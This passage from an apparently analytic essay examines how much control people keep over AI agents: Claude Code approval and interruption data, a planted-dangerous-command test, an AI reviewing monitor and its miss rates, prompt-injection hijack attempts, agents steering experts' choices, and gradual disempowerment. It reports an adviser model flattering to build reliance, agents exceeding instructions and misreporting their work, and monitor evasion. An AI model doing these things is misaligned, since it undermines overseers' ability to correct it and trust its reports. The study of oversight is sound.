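Oberman also asks when an adviser trained to win approval would deliberately build reliance. In one example, a flattering message lowers approval by 0.1 points in the current round but raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 points to every later round. If each round counts 5 per cent less than the one before, it takes 15 further rounds to make up for the loss, so flattery is worthwhile only if the conversation lasts at least 16 rounds. If the relationship has no end, the adviser keeps building reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows about 47 per cent of its advice.

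Testing the adviser once, before release, does not protect against this, because reliance is low then and grows later. Clearing the adviser's influence every few rounds removes the incentive to build reliance, if the resets are frequent enough. A firm limit on reliance protects part of what the person can guarantee. But neither measure reverses changes the advice has already caused.

These results follow from assumed equations rather than observations of real people. In the model, reliance grows with flattery whether or not the advice is good, and the person never reads a message critically and forms a different plan. Both assumptions make advice look more dangerous than it may be. But the model also leaves out the loss of skills through disuse and changes in what people want, which could make advice more dangerous. The model does show convincingly that the right to ignore advice is weak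 evidence of control. If a supervisor asks an AI agent to write a plan and then asks the same agent whether to approve it, the second answer is not an independent check on the first.

### What makes a choice decisive

We can test whether a choice decides the outcome by asking whether the result would have changed to match if the supervisor had wanted something else. Setting a goal passes this test only if the delegate could also have achieved the alternatives. The delegate must also settle any open details that matter to the supervisor as the supervisor would wish.

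For approval to decide the outcome, the approver also needs independent information and a workable alternative. When an AI model chose the Perseverance rover's waypoints, engineers checked the commands in simulation, which gave them information that didn't come from the model. If they had rejected the route, they could have planned one themselves, as they had for years. Their approval could therefore decide where the rover drove, even if they never rejected a route. A programmer might face the same one-bit choice, to approve or reject, over 4,000 lines of code that an AI agent delivers an hour before a deadline. If the programmer has only the agent's summary to go by, has no time to amend the code, and would miss the deadline by rejecting it, they will probably approve it whether it is good or bad.

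Approval rates don't show how much a supervisor influences the outcome. As Aghion and Tirole point out, delegates tend not to propose what they expect a supervisor to overrule, so a supervisor who never rejects a proposal may have a great deal of influence or none.

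## How much do people decide when they supervise AI agents?

Programmers were the first large group to give AI agents long jobs, so most of the evidence about supervising agents comes from software. Much of it concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A user describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Users make most of the decisions about what to do but few about how to do it. They also approve almost every command the agent proposes, and in one test they approved most of the dangerous ones too.

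### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) divides sessions into turns, each lasting from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew much longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling slightly. Turn length is how long the agent ran, whereas a robot's neglect time is how long it could run acceptably. Turn length is a rough measure because a faster model can finish the same job in a shorter turn.

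As users gained experience, they more often let the agent act without any manual approval, from about 20 per cent of sessions among those with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers refuse to approve a bad step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, although experienced users may also take on harder jobs that need more correction.

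In 32 per cent of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrected a mistake. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5 per cent changed the requirements. On complex jobs, the agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Such choices can matter a great deal, but the agent decides which options to offer.

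Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest jobs doubled. Anthropic (2025) also surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 and studied their use of Claude Code. According to sanand0's summary of that study, *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, the number of actions the agent took in a row without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 in six months.

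Fewer interventions could mean that the agent needed less correction or that people noticed fewer mistakes. The higher success rate favours the first explanation, but Claude, the model behind the agent, also judged success. Claude did most of the other classifying in the February study, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions. The study covers only one company's models, and its data on whole sessions come almost entirely from software work.

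The study also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them. The true figure is probably lower, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Involvement was less common in complex jobs (67 per cent of actions) than in the simplest ones (87 per cent). Checking every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

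### Clicking "approve"

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97 per cent by August, and that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent asked them to approve.

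Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore tested whether people would stop a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the planted commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

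Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges too risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic sells the product and published the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual or more intent on finishing the coding task. The result is strong evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command out of habit, but weaker evidence of how often a programmer would do so when looking after a company's real database. The decline over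 a session is easier to believe because it fits the older finding that attention drifts during monitoring.

Outside organisations tested auto mode but not the human reviewers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding work. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response, it missed 7 per cent of Apollo's attacks, down from 12 per cent. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 720 times to hijack agents with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. No attempt succeeded against the three Claude models it tested with auto mode on. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant confirmation requests don't make people behave safely, but wanted more independent verification of the security claims.

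Many users had already stopped approving each action. As of June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. Auto mode has since become the default in recent versions for terminals and a popular code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Other companies use similar systems. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its reviewing model blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it examines, and that about 7 per cent of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. Someone who uses such a mode replaces dozens of small decisions about permissions with one high-level choice to let a second model decide.

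### What a refusal reveals

We can turn these rates into bits with the entropy formula for a yes-or-no choice.

| Decision | How often the user says no or steps in | Most information per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Permission request, March 2026 | 7 per cent | 0.37 bits |
| Permission request, August 2026 | 3 per cent | 0.19 bits |
| Interruption of a turn, experienced users | 9 per cent | 0.44 bits |
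| Approval of a plan | 39 per cent | 0.96 bits |

These are upper limits for the yes or no alone, because some answers are predictable. A user who also explains what is wrong supplies more.

The limits also don't show what the information is about. Suppose 1 command in 100 is dangerous, and people refuse 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and 3 per cent of safe ones. Out of 10,000 commands, they would refuse about 14 of the 100 dangerous ones and 297 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only about 4 per cent of refusals would stop a dangerous command.

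In this example, there are 0.081 bits of uncertainty about whether a command is dangerous. Knowing whether the person refused it removes only about 0.0015 bits of that uncertainty, or less than 2 per cent. Nearly all of the 0.19 bits of information in the decision are therefore unrelated to danger. Some of that information may be useful, since people can have good reasons to refuse a safe command, such as preferring another method.

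Fatigue makes the refusals even less informative. If people kept refusing 3 per cent of safe commands throughout a session, the information their refusals give about danger would fall from 0.0023 bits per request early on to 0.00008 after 50 requests. At that point they would be refusing dangerous commands only slightly more often than safe ones.

The reviewing model does much better on this measure. In Anthropic's March tests, it blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and missed 17 per cent of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. If 1 command in 100 were dangerous, as before, its decisions would supply about 0.052 bits about danger, roughly 35 times as much as people's refusals. The comparison is rough because the figures for the model and for people come from different commands, and the 17 per cent is based on nine misses in 52 cases. But even if the model missed half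 of the dangerous actions, its decisions would still be far more informative than the testers'.

### Where attention is best spent

These figures suggest that people should spend less time on routine permission requests. Suppose someone spends five seconds on each of 1,000 requests, ten of which are dangerous. This takes 83 minutes and, at the testers' rate, stops 1.4 of the dangerous commands on average. The reviewing model would stop 8.3 of them and wrongly block four safe ones. The person could then spend the 83 minutes reviewing the twelve or so blocked commands, at almost seven minutes each, or studying several plans.

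This wouldn't catch the 1.7 dangerous commands that the model missed. If such a command could do irreversible harm, it is safer to deny the agent access or have a person review that kind of action. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

Plans deserve attention because one decision can redirect all the work that follows, and because people can reject a plan before the agent does work that would be wasted. Counting bits alone wouldn't favour plans, since twenty permission requests at 0.19 bits each allow up to 3.9 bits, four times as many as one plan. The rejection rate suggests that people read plans more critically than commands, but it doesn't show that they catch bad plans, because Anthropic's experiment planted a dangerous command and not a flawed plan.

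Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as made by the user or the agent. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction from the user led to an average of ten actions and 2,400 words of output.

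One instruction from an expert led the agent to take about 12 actions and write 3,200 words, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Yet the experts' sessions succeeded more often. Even when Anthropic compared similar jobs, novices reached a verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, while people rated intermediate or above did so in 28 to 33 per cent. When a session ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of everyone else. People can therefore steer an agent well even when they give it little input relative to the work it does.

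These results don't prove that expertise caused the success. The model rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert. The percentages also weight every decision equally. An agent that made 30 per cent of the planning decisions might have chosen the database that everything else depends on, or only the names of a few menus.

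### Which decisions developers keep

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits before the job, planning it with the agent, watching the work and reviewing the result. They talked most about reviewing and rarely watched the agent at work. They usually split projects into small jobs that an agent could finish quickly, which made watching less necessary.

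The developers reviewed code more closely when more was at stake. One approved every line of important software, because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Developers could also keep control by choosing the tests. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the designer wanted. The tests would then specify the goal in detail, and the agent could choose any code that met it.

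In practice, the developers often relied on weaker evidence. Several assumed the agent had followed its plan, and many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed summaries and trusted the agent most in areas they knew least about. One shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit". These shortcuts save time, but they can leave the reviewer without independent information, especially if the agent also wrote the tests. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. People who delegate longer jobs may also supervise differently.

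Park and colleagues, who adapted Sheridan's five roles to coding agents, watched 19 developers work on their own projects and analysed 102 discussions on Reddit. Planning now includes most of what Sheridan called teaching, because a plan in ordinary language also serves as the agent's instructions. Some developers listed what the agent must not do and which files it could change. They said careful plans let them leave agents alone for longer and correct them less. Developers might plan another job or watch videos while an agent worked, so Park and colleagues added "wait" as a separate stage. One developer still wrote the code for difficult architectural decisions by hand, partly because doing so forced them to understand what the agent was building.

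Understanding matters because serious mistakes can be hard to spot. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and sorted the failures that users described into 23 kinds, such as exceeding the user's instructions or misreporting what the agent had done. The study then asked 73 experienced users to judge examples, and the failures they rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These ratings don't measure how many failures people actually miss, but they suggest that supervisors who step in only when something looks wrong may miss some of the most serious ones.

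A small experiment found a similar problem in finished work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science test that a large company gives to job applicants. Participants who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more willing to leave parts unfinished so that they could break the problem down and check the agent's output.

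Scientists face the same trade-off when they delegate research. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, argues that someone who hands a data analysis to an agent needs to know which methods it used, which files it opened and whether others can reproduce the result.

### Whose judgement is it?

Even when a person makes a decision, the agent may have real authority over it. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in a randomised trial (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, October 2026). They asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, with Claude Code's help, and recommend whether to expand or end it. People usually assume that experts who delegate such work still make the decisions that matter (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026).

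In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the analysts had to make four choices, each with two defensible options. They chose how to measure success (by the harvest per hectare or per dollar of operating costs), how to compare the farms, which farms to include and how much weight to give each one. For every choice, and for the final recommendation, a secret coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for it.

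In the four choices, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. If they followed the agent equally often whichever way the coin fell, each choice contains 1 bit of information, of which 0.42 bits come from the coin. That leaves at most 0.58 bits for the analyst's judgement and everything else that varied. Reversing the agent's preference usually reversed the decision, so the analysts had much less influence than their right to choose suggested.

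The agent seems to have influenced the recommendation mainly through these earlier choices. The options it had favoured in the four choices were alone enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. When the agent argued directly for a recommendation, it shifted the result by an estimated 17 percentage points, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. A supervisor who makes only the final decision may therefore have little control over it.

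More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Asking people how much an AI system influenced them is evidently a poor way to find out. Turner suggests telling the agent to point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently.

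Both options in this trial were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and analysts with no strong preference might sensibly save their effort. They might have resisted more if a real client had depended on the answer. The trial covered one task of about an hour, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the result is unflattering to the company that makes the agent.

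### A hundred years of machine work

AI systems now do most of some kinds of work at the companies that build them. According to an Anthropic securities filing reported by Infobae in October 2026, Claude made over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it line by line. Anthropic separately estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models.

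| What we count | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Code contributions at Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 90 per cent |
| Execution decisions by Claude Code and its users | About 80 per cent |
| Planning decisions by Claude Code and its users | About 30 per cent |
| Research and development work that Claude led at Anthropic, August 2026 | 26 per cent |

The rows show that the share of code an AI system writes is a poor guide to its share of the decisions about what to build. They cover different people and periods, so we can't treat them as steps on one scale.

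An even more extreme case is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they worked about 880,000 hours, or about 100 years for a single agent running nonstop.

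Choosing this problem from the seven Millennium Prize problems takes 2.8 bits, which works out to about 313,000 hours of machine work per bit. Choosing it from 1,000 open problems would take 10 bits, lowering the ratio to 88,000 hours per bit. Neither figure measures how much the choice mattered. To measure that, we would need to compare the value of this proof with what the same computing power could otherwise have achieved.

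OpenAI's staff presumably chose the problem, how much computing power to use and when to publish. Whether a person also supplied the method is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the approach after hearing about unpublished work he did with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people contributed the main idea as well as the goal, although the agents did the same amount of work either way.

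People could also check the result without repeating that work, because a computer verified every step of the proof. This gave them much better grounds for accepting it than a programmer has after skimming an agent's summary. They still had to make sure that the theorem was the one they wanted, because a proof checker can confirm only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In November, with a great deal of help from AI, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof for the case with no outside force.

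## How should a measure of collective influence count high-level choices?

Elections have long let people direct a large delegate, the government, with a few bits of information. Voters choose among a handful of candidates every few years, and the winners then make thousands of decisions on their behalf. Counting bits makes voters look almost powerless, even though a single vote can be worth thousands of dollars when measured by what the election changes. Neither measure shows whether the government still responds to the result.

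### Three bits every four years

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argues that elections let people express too little. Choosing one of eight candidates conveys three bits, and the voter then has to wait four years to send three more. Tang counts one bit for a referendum and two for a mayoral race with four plausible candidates.

A vote among eight candidates carries at most 3 bits of information, and usually less, because a person is rarely equally likely to vote for each one. Ten million voters therefore supply up to 30 million bits, but the winner's name carries at most 3, so most of the information in the votes is lost when they are counted.

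Tang compares this to an internet connection with a fast download and almost no upload. Government decisions reach people quickly, but people can correct the government only every four years, which is too slow for a pandemic or a wave of AI-generated scams. Tang's remedy is to give people more ways to be heard between elections, such as Taiwan's online petitions, participatory budgeting (in which residents help decide how to spend public money), online signature collection for referendums and annual Presidential Hackathon. In a dispute over Uber, the government used Polis, an online tool in which people respond to each other's written statements. According to Tang, the responses showed that taxi drivers, Uber drivers and their passengers agreed on most issues.

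Some of these methods also give people more options. In an interview on archive.tw (2025), Tang says that a standard poll forces people to take a side, such as for or against new housing, whereas deliberation can generate new ideas. A third option that most people prefer may be worth more to them than any number of extra votes on the first two.

More upload doesn't guarantee more influence, though. A comment of 600 characters carries about 600 bits, 200 times as much as a vote among eight candidates, but it has no effect if nobody reads it. If officials have an AI system condense 100,000 such comments into a page of 3,000 characters, at most 3,000 of the 60 million bits remain. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that this kind of summary is never neutral, because it determines which information reaches officials. The article calls for summaries that preserve disagreement,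 that people can trace back to the original comments and contest, and that have a clear connection to decisions. Without that connection, a petition system's traffic could double every year without increasing citizens' influence.

### What one vote is worth

Another approach is to estimate the chance that a vote decides the election and multiply it by what depends on the result. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, did the first part for the 2008 US presidential election. Each state has a number of electoral votes, and nearly all states give theirs to whoever wins the state. One person's vote therefore decides the presidency only if the state would otherwise be tied and the winner needs that state:

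chance of deciding = chance that the state is necessary × chance that it is tied, if it is necessary.

A week before the election, Gelman and his co-authors calculated both chances from state forecasts based on the latest polls. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. A voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had a chance of about 1 in 10 million.

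Now suppose that one candidate's policies would leave each of 330 million Americans 1,000 dollars better off than the other's. This figure is invented, but it makes the stakes 330 billion dollars. An average vote for the better candidate then has an expected effect of

330 billion ÷ 60 million = 5,500 dollars.

Nearly all of this goes to other people. The voter's own expected gain is less than two thousandths of a cent.

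The effect also depends heavily on where the voter lives. Gelman's later post *chance vote will decide election* (2016) puts the chance of deciding that year's election at 1 in a million in New Hampshire and Colorado and about 1 in a billion or less in the least competitive states. With the same invented stakes, a vote would be worth 330,000 dollars at the top of this range and 330 dollars or less at the bottom, although a choice between two candidates carries at most one bit in every state. Gelman considers the 1-in-a-million figures solid and the 1-in-a-billion figures speculative.

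Readers of the post objected that courts and recounts, not single votes, settle elections this close. Gelman replied that one vote can trigger the recount. Suppose a candidate's chance of winning a disputed count rises steadily from 0 at 500 votes behind to 1 at 500 votes ahead. One more vote then adds only a thousandth to that chance, but at a thousand different margins instead of one, so the estimate stays about the same. Fraud is a harder problem, because an honest vote would matter less than the formula implies if cheats stepped in whenever an election was nearly tied. Gelman's answer, that interference might lower the chance of a vote being decisive from 1 in a million to 0.9 in a million, is convincing only if interference is rare.

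Actual results provide a check for smaller elections. Mulligan and Hunter (2001), in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, found that about one in every 100,000 votes in US congressional elections, and one in 15,000 in state legislative elections, went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. A vote in a smaller election is more likely to be decisive, but less depends on the result.

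The figure of 5,500 dollars also holds only if the voter picks the better candidate. A vote for the worse one has an expected effect of minus 5,500 dollars, so someone who is right 80 per cent of the time adds 3,300 dollars on average.

Across 130 million voters, these average effects would total 715 billion dollars, more than twice the 330 billion at stake in the election. The excess comes from the same double counting as in the but-for test. When a candidate wins by one vote, each of that candidate's supporters could have prevented the win by staying at home. The pivotal-vote calculation is useful for someone deciding whether to vote, but dividing the stakes among voters requires something like Shapley's rule, which would give interchangeable voters about 2,500 dollars each.

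### Why institutions serve people

The calculation assumes that the winner of an election governs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could stop being true even if elections continue.

They argue that people keep institutions serving their interests explicitly, through votes, strikes and choices about what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need people. States need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gives them reasons to educate the population and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders. Companies need workers, and the workers' wages pay for much of what companies sell. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

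AI could weaken the implicit kind. If AI systems do most of the work, the state can tax their profits instead of people's wages, and automated forces can keep order without officers who might refuse. Citizens would still have their votes, but the government would have less to lose by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which rely on revenue such as oil money and can become more independent of their citizens. AI could have this effect without any system seeking power. Companies and governments that keep people in charge of every decision may be outcompeted by those that don't.

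A government could protect living standards by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for money just as the state stopped depending on them.

The evidence from oil is mixed. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments compete for their votes. Explicit control can evidently survive when a government depends somewhat less on its people. But pensioners live in societies that still need most other adults, and Kulveit and colleagues observe that nobody has ever seen implicit control disappear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If societies that neglected their people also became worse at building and maintaining AI,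 the process might stall.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even though a person is involved in all of it.

### Voting without influence

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible result around 2049. Voters still elect representatives, who formally ratify recommendations from AI systems, but real power has moved to those systems. Kulveit and colleagues similarly describe politicians who keep their formal authority but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

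Suppose both candidates in the earlier example would follow nearly the same AI advice in office, so that the difference between them falls from 1,000 dollars per person to 10. The expected effect of a vote then drops from 5,500 dollars to 55, even though the number of candidates, the bits in a ballot and the chance of deciding the election stay the same. Measuring the stakes therefore detects a loss of influence that counting bits would miss, provided that we compare what the candidates would actually do rather than what they promise.

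But a small difference between candidates can also be a sign of strong public influence, because both may have adopted the policy that most voters want. Candidates who follow the public, unlike those who follow the AI system, would change their policies if voters changed their minds.

### Agency on the scale of a civilization

Two 2026 papers try to define what humanity as a whole could lose. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This requires four things: the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting; enough variety of response to deal with disturbances; and parts whose aims fit those of the whole. Humanity showed such a loop when scientists noticed the ozone layer thinning, governments agreed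 to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover.

On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, since disruption alone can keep them from achieving their goals. The definition is harder to apply to humanity than to a company, because humanity has no central authority and no agreed list of goals. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating each other.

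*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) represents human agency as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). To score well, people must be able, through their institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates, but they don't need to supervise every action. A low score at one moment isn't necessarily a permanent loss of agency, because people may still have a realistic way to restore it.

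Sienicki and Sienicki present the number as shorthand, not a calibrated scale. They also do not specify how influence is distributed among people, so a score of 0.5 could describe a society where everyone has moderate influence or one where a small group has a great deal.

### Three invented societies

Three imaginary societies show why the distribution matters. Each has a million people.

In Market, every person makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices a year, and each choice makes a difference of one dollar to that person alone. In Assembly, everyone votes on ten yes-or-no questions a year, and each answer makes a difference of 1,000 dollars to every person. In Button, one official decides once a year whether to press a button, and the decision makes a difference of 10,000 dollars to every person.

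| | Market | Assembly | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most bits people can supply | 1 billion | 10 million | 1 |
| Most bits in the results | 1 billion | 10 | 1 |
| Total stakes, in dollars | 1 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Average share of the stakes, in dollars | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Median share of the stakes, in dollars | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Effective number of choosers | 1 million | 1 million | 1 |

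A count of bits ranks Market far above Assembly, although Market's people decide only a tenth as much. The estimate of 400 gigabits per second for all humanity has the same bias.

Total stakes correct this but can't separate Assembly from Button, and neither can the average. The median can, because it describes the person in the middle, who in Button decides nothing. (The shares divide each vote's stakes equally among the voters.)

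The last row uses a formula that economists apply to market concentration, which divides 1 by the sum of the squares of each person's share of the total. With a million equal shares, the effective number of choosers is a million. If an official controlled half the stakes and a million people shared the other half, the effective number would be only 4, although the median share would still be 5,000 dollars, so both figures are worth reporting. A low effective number isn't always a fault, since many people want a small group of judges to decide criminal cases, but a measure of collective influence should show it.

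### What an indicator could record

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking statistics such as AI's share of economic output, the complexity of legislation and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. These would be useful warnings, but the last one counts every major decision equally. A company could lower its fraction by having people approve hundreds of routine contracts while an AI system chose its strategy.

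A better indicator would be a register that records, for each high-level choice, how many people share it, what real alternatives they have, how much is at stake, how informed they are, whether they can reverse it, and whether outcomes follow the choice.

The number of people who take part is the easiest of these to measure, because election returns and an organisation's own rules show it. A government could inflate it by inviting a million people to comment and leaving the decision to one office. The number can also be misleading when people share a source of advice. If a million voters ask the same AI system how to vote and do as it suggests, the effective number of choosers is close to one. Chin and colleagues warn that the scattered mistakes of many people then become the shared mistakes of a few systems. Tang similarly told the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that a country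 with powerful servers has spread out terminals rather than power if people in Silicon Valley or Beijing still control the models and their governance.

The options on paper are also easy to count, but they may not be real alternatives. Chin and colleagues report that, by late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88 per cent of the market in which businesses pay to connect their software to language models. A ministry with bids from ten suppliers might therefore be choosing among three underlying models. An auditor could run all ten systems on the same past cases and count how many give clearly different results. Without such a test, anyone can raise the count by adding near-copies or options that no sensible person would pick.

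Budgets and forecasts allow rough estimates of a decision's stakes. An official who wants to look important can inflate the estimate by keeping a disastrous option under consideration, and one who wants to avoid attention can split a large decision into hundreds of small ones.

A signature on an approval form is poor evidence that the signer knew what they were approving. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. The company's internal investigation reportedly traced the slogan to a generative AI tool. Chin and colleagues cite reports that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, that some signed without opening the attachments, and that nobody submitted the slogan itself for approval. Logs can already record who opened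 a file, and planted errors, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, can test whether reviewers notice problems. If these checks were used to measure influence, though, reviewers could open files without reading them, and managers could plant only errors that are easy to spot.

A measure should test in practice whether an organisation can reverse a decision to delegate work to AI. The payments company Klarna sharply slowed its hiring after reporting that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and the company promised to hire people again. This remedy works only while enough people still have the skills. An organisation could check by running a service without its AI system for a day and recording what goes wrong, although holding the test on the quietest day of the year would make it too easy.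 A cancellation clause in a contract is much weaker evidence that the decision can be reversed, because the organisation can keep the clause while losing the skills and records it would need.

It is hardest to measure whether outcomes follow the choice, because that depends on what would have happened if people had chosen differently. Close elections offer one test. Towns where a party barely won should resemble towns where it barely lost, so later differences in policy probably come from the result. Services that handle many requests can use the log-based floor from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. A single national decision has no such comparison, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many social systems lack any outside reference point.

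This entry is also open to manipulation. A city could hold fifty votes a year on parks and street names and carry out every result faithfully, while officials chose the AI system that assesses everyone's benefit claims without a vote. The register would look excellent if it left out that choice. An independent body should decide which decisions the register includes, first identifying the outcomes that affect people most and then tracing the decisions behind them.

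The six entries should also stay separate. If Assembly's government ignored every vote, Assembly could still score well on participation, alternatives, informed voters and reversibility, and an average of all six would hide the fact that its people decide nothing.
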